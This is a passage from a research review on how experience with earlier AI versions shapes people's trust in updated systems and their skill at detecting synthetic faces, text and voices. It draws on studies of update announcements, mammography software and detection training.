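*How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024) is the most direct test of carry-over between versions, but also one of the smallest, with 27 participants. They tried out what they thought was a voice assistant for cars, giving it three batches of ten commands, such as opening a window or playing music. Between batches, the researchers said they had upgraded the system. Its accuracy in each batch was 50%, 70% or 90%, so an "upgrade" could make it better, worse or no different.

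After each batch, participants estimated how often the current version had been right. Their estimates depended on its actual accuracy, and the previous version's accuracy had no detectable effect. Their impressions of the first two versions also had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the third. This suggests that people may quickly set aside their experience with a bad version when they know they have a new one and can see how well it works.

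But the study was too small to rule out carry-over. Even the effect of the current version's accuracy, which varied from 50% to 90%, was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), so a smaller effect of the previous version could easily have gone undetected. Participants also described ten commands they had just given, which is easier than predicting how a new version will perform. Carry-over might be stronger before people have seen the new version do anything.

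Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested the effect of an announcement more directly. Their 300 participants saw a simulated AI identify either shapes or animals. It was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Participants got no feedback, but half of the items were familiar, such as circles or cats, so they could spot some of the errors.

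Before the AI improved again, some participants saw a message saying that its model had been updated. Others saw an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better or no message. Without a message, trust recovered only partly, although the AI was as accurate as at the start. With the update message, trust rose above its original level. On a seven-point scale, it ended about 0.7 points higher than without a message, for both shapes and animals. Trust had fallen by about the same amount when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%.

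So telling people about an update can overcome distrust that better performance alone doesn't remove. It may also make them too trusting, since the updated AI was no more accurate than the original one. A trust questionnaire has no correct score, so the experiment can't show which level of trust was better calibrated. It also doesn't show what happens when a company announces an improvement that isn't real, because the AI improved for everyone.

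The message also acknowledged that participants had lost trust in the AI and expressed hope that they could trust it again. A six-second pause followed to make the update seem real. An ordinary line in a product's release notes might have much less effect.

Greater trust after an update may not lead to greater reliance. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, told all their participants halfway through that the AI had been updated. The updated AI gave everyone the same recommendations, but its reasons for them changed more for some people than for others. Participants noticed the new reasons but showed no reliable sign of following the recommendations more or less often because of them. When participants predicted loan defaults, a subject they knew something about, their stated trust depended partly on whether the new reasons fitted what they already believed. Because everyone was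 told about the update, the experiment can't show what effect the announcement itself had.

A notice could also give the new version's accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. A stated figure could therefore help someone who has not yet tried the new version, as long as it applies to their kind of work.

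Announcements probably matter most for people who have given up on a system, since they see none of its new answers. These experiments can't show whether an announcement would lead them to try it again, because all the participants had to keep using the updated AI.

### Updates that make a system worse

If people are generally slow to change their minds, they should lose trust slowly when a system gets worse and regain it slowly when the system improves. Pareek and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence of the slow loss. In the first change, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, but average trust fell only from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. People who had trusted the AI more at first also tended to trust it more afterwards. But it is unclear how far trust should have fallen on this scale, and participants could not recognise errors on the unfamiliar items.

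Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell when an update is harmful. They analysed data from 280 people who helped train an agent, a program that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then selected a new version that agreed with their corrections. Some new versions were worse than the old ones, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

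Most participants then watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board where they had made their corrections, and another on a board the researchers selected because the two versions' scores differed most there. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, the second group made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first group.

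Solomon and colleagues see the low figure as a sign that people assume updates are improvements. This may be partly right, especially since participants had given the corrections themselves. But some harmful updates probably looked good on the board that the first group saw. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the correction board, but only 65% improved its average score across all the boards. Participants who accepted a harmful update after watching the agent do better on one board may have been misled by that example rather than by too much trust in updates.

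The experiment is still good evidence that the choice of examples matters. The first group was better at judging whether an update helped on the board it had seen (89.8% against 77.7% when the update did help), but not on other boards. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking users which they prefer would not identify the more useful one.

A good comparison for the librarian would show the old and new chatbots answering the questions where their answers differ most in quality, including some where the new one does worse. Choosing those questions requires knowing the right answers. Solomon and colleagues had an exact scoring rule for their game, but chatbot developers have no such rule for most of what people ask. A company could also choose only the examples that make its new model look good.

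The experiment doesn't test whether a notice alone is enough. The group that received only a notice could not reject the new version, so its results can't show how well those people would have judged it.

Solomon and colleagues also cite a 2020 conference paper for the finding that users often maintain their trust in a system when an update makes it worse. This would be important evidence of inertia in the other direction. However, the paper does not appear in dblp's bibliography of that conference, *25th IUI 2020* (2020), and the page numbers in the citation belong to other papers. The finding should not count as established unless someone locates the original study.

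### Mammography

Radiologists have used software to help find breast cancer for more than two decades, and its quality has changed a great deal. Older computer-aided detection programs marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. Nearly all the marks were false alarms, partly because so few women who attend screening have cancer.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities. At the seven that adopted computer-aided detection software, the share of women without cancer who received a clear result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance.

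A larger American study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), also found no benefit. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. A radiologist who had used these programs for years would have had good reason to doubt them.

Newer systems, which use deep learning to learn from large numbers of example images, have done much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and selected the mammograms that a second radiologist would read. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The false-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI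 and 1.4% without, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

In results from 2026, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening may have missed these cancers. The results showed that AI screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening on this measure.

Mammography would be a good field for studying carry-over, because some radiologists know the older programs well and others have never used them. But none of these studies tested whether experience with the older software affects how radiologists use the newer systems. They show that the technology improved, but not whether radiologists' trust has increased to match.

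## How well people recognise synthetic media from newer generators

Unlike radiologists, who usually know which software they are using, people looking at a picture online often don't know which generator made it, or whether any did, so they have to rely on the signs of fakery they have learned. If they learned those signs from older images, they may take newer fakes for real because the old flaws are missing. Studies of how well people recognise synthetic images can test part of this idea, but few record which fakes the participants had seen before.

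### How generators and their flaws changed

The first realistic synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. During training, one part of a GAN makes images while a competing part tries to tell them apart from real photographs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *GAN-generated Faces Detection*, trace the method to 2014, when it could produce faces of only 32 by 32 pixels. PG-GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, released between 2017 and 2020, made much larger and more convincing faces.

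PG-GAN often produced oddly shaped hair and eyes of different colours or sizes, and StyleGAN often left blobs in the background (Lago, Pasquini and colleagues, *More Real than Real*, 2021). StyleGAN2 removed nearly all of these flaws. Wang and colleagues report that every GAN up to StyleGAN3 produces pupils with slightly irregular outlines, which software can measure. This flaw probably doesn't help people recognise synthetic faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues had annotators look for visible flaws, and the annotators found no abnormal pupils in 100 StyleGAN2 faces or 100 StyleGAN3 faces.

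Diffusion models came next. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a written description. Users could now ask for whole scenes, which gave the generator much more to get wrong. In March 2023, images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump being arrested spread widely on social media. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports that these images had distorted hands and shadows that didn't match the objects casting them. It also describes diffusion images with waxy skin, objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings, and scenes that make little social sense, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

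More recently, chatbots have started generating images. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) describes how systems such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana use language models to follow complicated requests that diffusion models often get wrong. The flaws in these systems' images also differ from those of earlier generators. The table shows how often Guo and colleagues' annotators saw certain flaws in faces from a GAN, a diffusion model and a chatbot.

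| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | None | None |
| Left and right earrings don't match | Over 50% | 21–50% | None |
| Left and right sides of glasses don't match | Over 50% | None | None |
| Hair merges with skin | 21–50% | 21–50% | 1–20% |
| Skin too smooth | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Whole picture looks too perfect | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

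*Figures for earrings and glasses cover only the faces that had them. Data from Guo and colleagues.*

A different annotator labelled each generator's images, so some of these differences may come from the annotators, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels. The overall pattern is still clear. Someone who learned to compare earrings would find nothing wrong with the GPT-5 faces, because their flaw is a general look of perfection across the whole picture. Untrained participants in the same study recognised the GPT-5 faces as synthetic more often than the StyleGAN2 ones, so newer images are not always harder to spot.

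### Faces from three generations of GANs

Lago and colleagues ran an early test of whether people could still recognise synthetic faces as generators improved. Between July and November 2020, volunteers looked at 30 faces for three seconds each. Half were real photographs, and PG-GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 had each generated five of the others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each image was synthetic. The researchers analysed ratings from 600 people, who were mostly European and had an average age of 28.

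Participants recognised 80% of the PG-GAN faces as synthetic, but only 26% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 1.32 for PG-GAN to 0.02 for StyleGAN and −0.68 for StyleGAN2. A negative value means people respond to some difference between synthetic and real faces but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Participants judged 68% of the StyleGAN2 faces to be real, compared with 52% of the real photographs.

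Participants' confidence varied little between types of image, averaging between 62 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, even for the StyleGAN2 faces that fooled most people. Among PG-GAN faces, they were most confident about the ones they judged most accurately, but among StyleGAN2 faces, they were most confident about the ones that fooled the most people. They were therefore badly calibrated about their own judgement, and they got no feedback showing this because they were never told the right answers. Their accuracy did not improve as they went through the 30 faces.

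Seeing the older fakes may even have made the newer ones more convincing. Each participant saw PG-GAN faces with mismatched eyes or strange hair mixed in with the StyleGAN2 faces. Anyone who concluded that fakes have such flaws would have had good reason to accept a face without them. They would then have been relying on an outdated check, as the librarian did, but one they had learned only minutes earlier.

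Comparison with another experiment gives this idea a little support. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) reports that Nightingale and Farid showed 315 people a mixture of real and StyleGAN2 faces, and that the participants were right 48.2% of the time. Lago and colleagues' participants were right about 56% of the real faces and 26% of the StyleGAN2 faces, an average of 41%. One would expect the lower figure if the obvious fakes made the others look real. But the two groups of participants differed, and three seconds isn't long to examine a face. A proper test would randomly assign some people to see only the newest fakes and others to see all three generations.

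The study also provides limited evidence about longer experience. Before the test, participants rated their familiarity with deepfakes from 1 (had not known they existed) to 5 (understood the technology or had tried to make some). More familiar participants were more accurate, but no more confident. This doesn't show that seeing earlier fakes helped with the newest ones, because Lago and colleagues don't break the result down by generator. The familiar participants may have been better only at recognising PG-GAN faces. The scale also combines having seen fakes with knowing how they work.

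### Why recent results disagree

Two recent experiments appear to conflict. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged 20 portraits, half of them real and half made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average. In Pavão's (2025) *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 users also judged 20 images at a time, including pictures of men and women made with Midjourney v7. They were right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

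The table adds three other experiments and gives separate figures for AI images and real photographs.

| Study | AI images | How the researchers chose or changed them | Source of real photographs | AI images caught | Real photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | Picked 450 of the most realistic from over 3,000 | Verified photographs found online | 76% | 74% |
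| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | Each generator copied every real portrait from its own description | Flickr portraits | 85% | 86% |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | Picked the most realistic of several attempts | Captioned web images | 52% | 56% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT | Adjusted colour, contrast and blur to match a real portrait | Flickr portraits | 28% | 58% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | Cropped to the inner face and turned grey | Laboratory portraits | 65% | 65% |

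*The figures for Kim and Kim and the 28% for Kramer and colleagues are calculated from other results in those papers.*

The apparent trend in these figures depends on which studies are compared. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people caught about 56% of AI images. A rise from there to Kim and Kim's 85% would suggest that the public has learned to spot fakes, while a fall to the 28% would suggest that fakes have become nearly undetectable. The 85% and the 28% come from images made within about a year of each other, so the passage of time can't explain the gap between them.

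How researchers choose the test images has a large effect on how well people recognise them. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. He wanted hard cases, and he points out that people who post AI images online also tend to choose their best ones. To measure the effect of such choices, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their hand-picked AI images and used the same prompts to make 482 more without picking among the results. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones.

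Hand-picking made the most difference for the most convincing images. When only 30–50% of people had recognised a hand-picked image as synthetic, the recognition rate for its unpicked counterparts was 31 percentage points higher on average. That is about as large as the difference between Kim and Kim's result and Pavão's. For images that more than 80% of people had recognised, the difference was only 4 points. Selection could therefore explain much of the disagreement, though the two experiments also used different generators.

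Two experiments with similar materials disagree even more. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to make portraits and took real photographs from a public collection of Flickr portraits, as Kim and Kim did. The 110 participants in the Kramer study were right only 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50 and a clear tendency to answer "real".

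One likely reason is that Kramer and colleagues edited the synthetic portraits. ChatGPT's pictures were of higher quality than many of the real ones, so the researchers adjusted the brightness, saturation, contrast and blur of each to match its real counterpart. This probably removed some of the polished look that helps people recognise newer synthetic images. If so, anyone with an ordinary photo editor could weaken this newest cue in the same way.

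The instructions may have mattered too. Kim and Kim began with four practice portraits, including one from each generator, and told people whether they had judged them correctly. Kramer and colleagues gave no feedback. They also told participants that a few obviously computer-generated images were there to check their attention, which may have led people to expect that fakes would be obvious. The ChatGPT images may also have come from different generators. Kramer and colleagues describe ChatGPT as passing their requests to the image model DALL·E, while Kim and Kim used what they call ChatGPT-4o's native image generation.

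Real photographs vary as much as synthetic ones in how often people identify them correctly. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who recognised a real photograph as real ranged from 28% to 92%, depending on the photograph. Kramer and colleagues reused photographs from Nightingale and Farid's earlier experiment, and participants in both experiments doubted much the same ones. But the difficulty of a real photograph isn't fixed. Participants accepted 58% of them as real when they appeared among ChatGPT portraits and 51% when they appeared among StyleGAN2 faces.

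The participants differ as well. Kim and Kim's volunteers found the test through online communities and social media. They received a score and a playful title at the end, which probably attracted people who enjoy this kind of challenge. Pavão recruited most of his participants through personal and professional contacts and social media. He suspects that they knew more about AI than most people do, but they did far worse than Kim and Kim's volunteers.

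Showing the same people images from several generators avoids some of these problems. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in disputes, such as spoiled food, dented cars and cracked screens. Six current generators then produced a version of each photograph from the same written description. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% of the time for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% for Flux-2-Max, the two strongest generators.

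This result shows how much generators of the same period can differ. Like the synthetic image of the Lancaster bridge, the pictures showed objects, so counting fingers could not help people recognise the synthetic ones.

### The cues people use

People looking for traces of AI in images mostly look at faces and hands. In *AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026), 100 people marked one or two places where they saw such traces in each of 52 synthetic images. They pointed at a person about 70% of the time, and faces and hands made up 62% of the items they chose. When a picture contained a person, they paid less attention to the background.

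This experiment shows where people look for signs of AI, but it can't show whether those signs help them identify fakes, because all the images were synthetic. Participants were asked to point out signs of AI, so they had to find something, and they might have pointed at the same hands in a real photograph. A cue is useful only if it is more common in fakes than in real pictures, which an experiment can test only by including both.

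In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, participants left 34,675 comments explaining why they thought an image was synthetic. About 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy, and 21% mentioned objects that couldn't work or didn't make sense. Yet when the researchers examined the 218 harder images, they found flawed objects in 59% and flawed anatomy in 51%.

The two sets of figures cover different images, so we can't conclude from them that people were looking for the wrong flaws. The comments include those on easy images, some of which had obvious anatomical errors, while the researchers examined only images that no more than 80% of people had recognised. A language model, GPT-3.5, sorted the comments and may have made mistakes.

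Viewing times provide better evidence that a quick check of the anatomy isn't enough. When the researchers randomly varied how long people could look at each image, going from one second to unlimited time raised accuracy by 18 points for images with flawed objects, but by only 11 points for images with flawed anatomy. People can often see a bad hand at once, but may need longer to notice that a backpack strap merges into a jacket, so a viewer who stops after checking the hands would miss the strap.

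Some of Lago and colleagues' participants described their strategies. Of those who were right at least 70% of the time, 67% mentioned looking at the background and 47% mentioned hair, compared with 14% and 13% of those who did no better than chance. The less accurate participants more often mentioned the face, including eyes and teeth, which the newest generator in the test drew well. This fits the idea that some people were relying on cues that no longer worked. But only about one participant in five described a strategy, and the percentages for the most accurate group are consistent with a group of only 15 people.

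The most popular cues in Kim and Kim's experiment were new ones. More than 60% of people who took the test on a phone said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, and a similar share said they had looked at texture. Phone users who reported looking at texture scored about 4 points higher, and those who reported looking for a painting-like appearance scored about 2.4 points higher, after accounting for age, sex and the other cues they reported. Among the smaller group who used computers, no cue clearly predicted accuracy.

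Even for phone users, the cues people said they had used explained less than 1% of the variation in scores beyond what other factors explained. Age and sex explained 26%, and people's answers about their exposure to AI, confidence and attitudes explained another 9%. Two people who both say they look at texture may be looking at different things, and one may be much better at seeing texture.

People can also rely on cues that were never very useful, rather than ones that have become outdated. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes an experiment in which people judged faces partly by how memorable and familiar they seemed, which didn't help. They were right to be more suspicious of attractive faces, but they made too little use of symmetry, which would have helped. Wrong answers about new images therefore don't by themselves show that people learned the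 wrong lesson from old ones.

None of these results measures the harm done by relying on hands to spot fakes. Researchers would have to show that people who check hands accept more fakes with normal hands than people who don't. Kim and Kim's list of cues included hands and fingers, but they report no separate result for them, and portraits show few hands. The earlier calculation with malformed hands shows how much such a rule could harm someone who keeps trusting it, but not how many people still trust it.

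### Text and voices

Looking for the obvious flaws of early text generators can mislead readers about newer ones. Kamali and colleagues mention research in which people took grammatical errors as a sign that an AI had written something. That may have been sensible when language models wrote clumsily, but today's chatbots rarely make such errors and people often do. A reader who still uses the rule may accuse human writers of using AI and accept fluent machine-written text as human.

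Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* that 4,600 participants across six experiments could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written online profiles for work, dating and holiday lets. Participants tended to think a person had written a profile if it used contractions or the word "I", or talked about family. Language models can easily produce all of these, and the researchers showed that AI-written profiles could use them to seem more human than profiles written by people.

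People who use chatbots a lot may do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, asked readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Five of the readers often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article, even though they had no special training. They relied partly on words that chatbots overuse, but also on how formal, original and clear the writing was.

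These readers had probably replaced older cues with newer ones, since overused words are typical of fluent chatbots rather than clumsy ones. Their experience seems to have helped. But a majority vote of five people is more accurate than most individuals, and results from five people who happen to be good at this can't show how heavy use affects everyone. The articles also came from models available by early 2025, and the words those models overuse may be as temporary as malformed hands as a cue.

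Kamali and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people rated synthetic speech as less clear than human speech, and a later one in which people couldn't tell the two apart in 20-second recordings. Synthetic voices have clearly improved, but the two studies can't show how much worse people have become at detecting them, because people in the first study rated clarity rather than trying to spot fakes.

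### Does more exposure help?

Studies generally find either no clear difference in how well people with more exposure to AI recognise new fakes, or a modest advantage for them. If early experience had badly distorted their judgement, they might have done worse. In Kim and Kim's study, people who reported encountering AI more often, on a scale from never to daily, were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users. According to *Human vs. AI* (2024), two earlier studies found no statistically significant effect of previous experience, although in one the experienced participants did slightly better.

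Exposure itself may explain little of the advantage in Kim and Kim's data. Older participants were much less accurate, and they also tended to report less exposure and less confidence. After the researchers adjusted for age, confidence and other differences, phone users whose exposure was one standard deviation higher scored only 0.07 standard deviations higher. This may understate the benefit of exposure. If exposure makes people both more accurate and more confident, adjusting for confidence would remove part of its effect.

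Confidence correlated with accuracy more strongly than exposure did, at 0.41 among phone users. This suggests that people had some idea of how good they were, though they rated their confidence after judging the portraits, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy they had found the task. In Sulimani and colleagues' experiment, where participants judged grey, cropped faces, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. People may know how well they are doing only when the differences between real and synthetic faces are fairly easy to see.

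Together, these results look more like continued learning than a handicap. People who encounter a lot of AI content see new images as well as old ones and sometimes find out which are synthetic, so they have chances to drop cues that no longer work. Someone who read a guide to spotting fakes in 2023 and has hardly thought about it since has had few such chances and might well do worse.

Exposure to AI images wasn't randomly assigned, so people who see them every day might have done well without the practice. Kim and Kim caution that their experiment doesn't show that people have improved over time.

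More exposure could also help overall even if early exposure does some harm. In a hypothetical example, people who have never paid attention to AI images catch 50% of current fakes, those who started in 2023 catch 60%, and those who started this year catch 70%. A survey that only compared people with and without experience would show that experienced people do better. It would not show that those who started in 2023 do 10 points worse than those who started this year, perhaps because they still trust some of their old cues.

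Asking people how often they see AI content doesn't distinguish those who first saw it in 2023 from those who first saw it last month, because both can answer "daily". Researchers would also need to ask when people began and what they have seen since. Better still, they could randomly assign people to study old fakes, new fakes or none, then test everyone on new ones.

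## What happens when people are taught a generator's flaws

Training experiments can show more clearly than surveys whether knowing about old flaws helps or harms people. Researchers teach people what to look for in fakes, then compare their scores with those of people who had a different lesson or none, or with their own earlier scores. The training gives people much the same list of things that look wrong in synthetic pictures as the librarian took away from 2023, though a short lesson with labelled examples is not the same as years of casual exposure.

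### General and specific lessons

Guo and colleagues had annotators catalogue the flaws in faces from five generators, then turned the catalogue into lessons and tested them on 524 people. Three of the generators were GANs (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD). The other two were the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and GPT-5.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one generator, which produced all the synthetic faces that person judged. In half the questions, people saw a single face and said whether it was real. In the other half, they saw a real face beside a synthetic one and picked the real one. They answered 20 questions, took a lesson and then answered 20 more about new images.

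Some people took a general lesson, which consisted of a five-minute video and ten practice questions that covered all five generators. Others took a specific lesson, which had a shorter video and five practice questions about the generator they had been assigned. The table shows how often people judged single faces correctly.

| Generator | Before general lesson | After | Before specific lesson | After |
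|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| SD3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

*Data from Guo and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%.*

Before any lesson, people judging StyleGAN2 faces did only slightly better than guessing, while those judging SD3.5 faces were right almost 90% of the time. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that anyone can notice the polished look of SD3.5 and GPT-5 faces, but the flaws in StyleGAN faces are small and local. Whatever these participants had learned from older fakes didn't stop most of them from recognising the newer ones.

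When people judged SD3.5 faces, the specific lesson raised their accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, but the general lesson lowered it by 6.8, even though it included SD3.5's flaws. For GPT-5, the specific lesson added 11.9 points and the general lesson added almost nothing. For StyleGAN2, the two lessons worked about equally well.

The difference in results between the two lessons is stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy. Everyone took a lesson, and the second test used different images from the first, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the second set was harder. But both groups judged the same SD3.5 images, and their changes in accuracy differed by 14.8 points.

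### Why the general lesson backfired

The general lesson led people in the SD3.5, StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups to call more real photographs fake. Guo and colleagues found no significant increase after the specific lessons. People in the SD3.5 group already caught more than 90% of the fakes before the general lesson, so it could help them very little. If they caught the same share afterwards, the 6.8-point fall in their overall accuracy means that they called about 14 more real photographs in every 100 fake.

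Guo and colleagues don't report sensitivity or response bias, but their side-by-side questions help separate the two. Each pair has exactly one real face, so a general tendency to say "fake" can't affect the answer. On these questions, people judging SD3.5 faces were right 92.7% of the time before the general lesson and 93.2% after it. They seem to have stayed as good at telling SD3.5 faces from real ones, but become more inclined to call a single face fake.

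A long list of flaws could have this effect because real photographs also contain blurred backgrounds, odd earrings and strange-looking hair. If each check wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, someone who makes five independent checks and rejects any picture that fails one will reject 23% of real photographs. Guo and colleagues also suggest that the mixture of flaws may have given people too much to think about.

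This suggests that old knowledge can cause a second problem, besides the false reassurance of the outdated check. If the librarian adds each new generator's flaws to her list and never removes the old ones, she may become steadily more likely to reject genuine photographs.

However, nobody in the experiment learned one generator's flaws and then judged another's images. The result suggests that mismatched cues hurt performance, but it doesn't measure how someone who knows only StyleGAN2's flaws would judge a GPT-5 face. A follow-up experiment could measure this by giving the existing StyleGAN2 lesson to people who are about to judge GPT-5 faces.

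Confidence rose from 3.41 to 3.78 on a five-point scale after the specific lessons, which were more useful than the general one. After the general lesson, it rose only from 3.49 to 3.57, a change that could be due to chance. These averages combine all five generators, so they can't show whether people in the SD3.5 group realised that the general lesson had made them less accurate.

### How long the lessons last

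Five months later, 342 of the participants returned, repeated the second test without seeing the lesson again, and then judged 20 new images. Accuracy on the repeated test had not fallen significantly for any combination of generator, lesson and type of question, and Guo and colleagues describe a similar pattern for the new images. But accuracy fell by 7.3 points in one group, and with only about 34 people for each generator and lesson, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate decline.

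The largest rise was among people who had taken the general lesson and judged single SD3.5 faces. Those who returned scored 79.8% straight after the lesson and 86.2% five months later, close to the group's starting score. The rise could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the extra suspicion wore off.

People also still reported using the cues. When they chose from a list, 78% said they looked for unnatural skin and 74% for an overly perfect style, though the list may have reminded some of them of these cues. Confidence fell from 3.67 to 3.41 among people who had taken a specific lesson, although their accuracy did not drop.

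The DISCERN-AI course also had lasting effects. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes tests with over 600 people, including a surprise test 20 days after the training. The course raised people's accuracy from below chance to above it, and they caught more fakes while mistaking fewer real faces for fakes.

Five months is long enough for a new generator to appear, so a person could still be using a lesson about one that has been replaced. Neither study shows that cues last three years, the time since the librarian saw her first image of a six-fingered child. People outside an experiment also see newer images in the meantime, and may learn from them to drop old cues.

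### Training on one generator and testing on another

Australian researchers warn that many people judge faces by visual cues that no longer work (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). The most direct test would be to teach people an older generator's flaws and then have them judge a newer generator's images. The nearest experiment went in the opposite direction, from newer to older.

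Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, trained 237 Americans using only StyleGAN3 faces as the fake examples, then tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and the older StyleGAN2. One group studied flaws in accessories, skin and backgrounds. A second saw real faces followed by a synthetic face of the same sex and race, to give a sense of how a generator combines features. A third did both. Everyone judged 32 faces before the training and 32 after each of two lessons.

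| | Before training | After first lesson | After second lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 faces caught | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| StyleGAN2 faces caught | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| Real faces accepted | 64% | 59% | 57% |

*The rates for the two generators are calculated from averages and differences that Chen and colleagues report.*

Chen and colleagues conclude that the skills people learned from StyleGAN3 did not transfer well to StyleGAN2, since people still caught far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces. But those faces, which the researchers took from an earlier experiment, had no obvious flaws and were much harder to catch from the start. A fairer measure of transfer is how much people improved.

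By that measure, the lessons transferred rather well. After the first lesson, d′ calculated from the group averages rose from 0.82 to 1.23 for StyleGAN3 and from about zero to 0.45 for StyleGAN2. People gained about as much sensitivity to the generator they had not studied as to the one they had. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

The two generators are also similar. Their developers trained both on the same collection of photographs, and both often produce mismatched earrings. Learning an old generator's flaws may keep helping people as long as new generators make the same kinds of mistakes. StyleGAN2 and GPT-5 differ much more, and GPT-5 made no such mistake in Guo and colleagues' sample.

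A second lesson made some people worse at recognizing real faces. People who started with above-average scores and studied only flaws accepted 76% of real faces as real at first, 62% after the first lesson and 54% after the second. People with similar starting scores in the other two groups accepted about 70% at the end. The lesson on flaws showed only synthetic faces, while the other lessons included real ones, which may have reminded people that real faces have oddities too.

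Training didn't eliminate overconfidence either. Before the first lesson, people were right 58% of the time, but their average confidence was about 79%. Between the two lessons, their accuracy fell slightly but their confidence didn't. After the second lesson, they were right 63% of the time, with an average confidence of about 83%.

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) covers the more relevant direction, from older generators to newer ones, but it tests computer programs, not people. Detectors trained on images from older diffusion models were tested on images from a version of SD3.5. They missed many more of the new fakes, which was a bigger problem than false alarms on human art, as one would expect from an outdated check. The researchers also wrote the prompts for the newer images differently, which may explain part of the drop in detection.

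People may cope better than these programs because they can notice flaws they haven't been taught. About 10% of Chen and colleagues' participants mentioned a flaw that the lessons hadn't covered, such as an extra tooth. But people in these experiments also became more suspicious, which a fixed program can't do.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Other training experiments also found that people catch more fakes after a lesson, but their results differ on how much of the gain is skill. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The lesson took about five minutes. It covered flaws in six StyleGAN3 faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and included ten practice questions with feedback.

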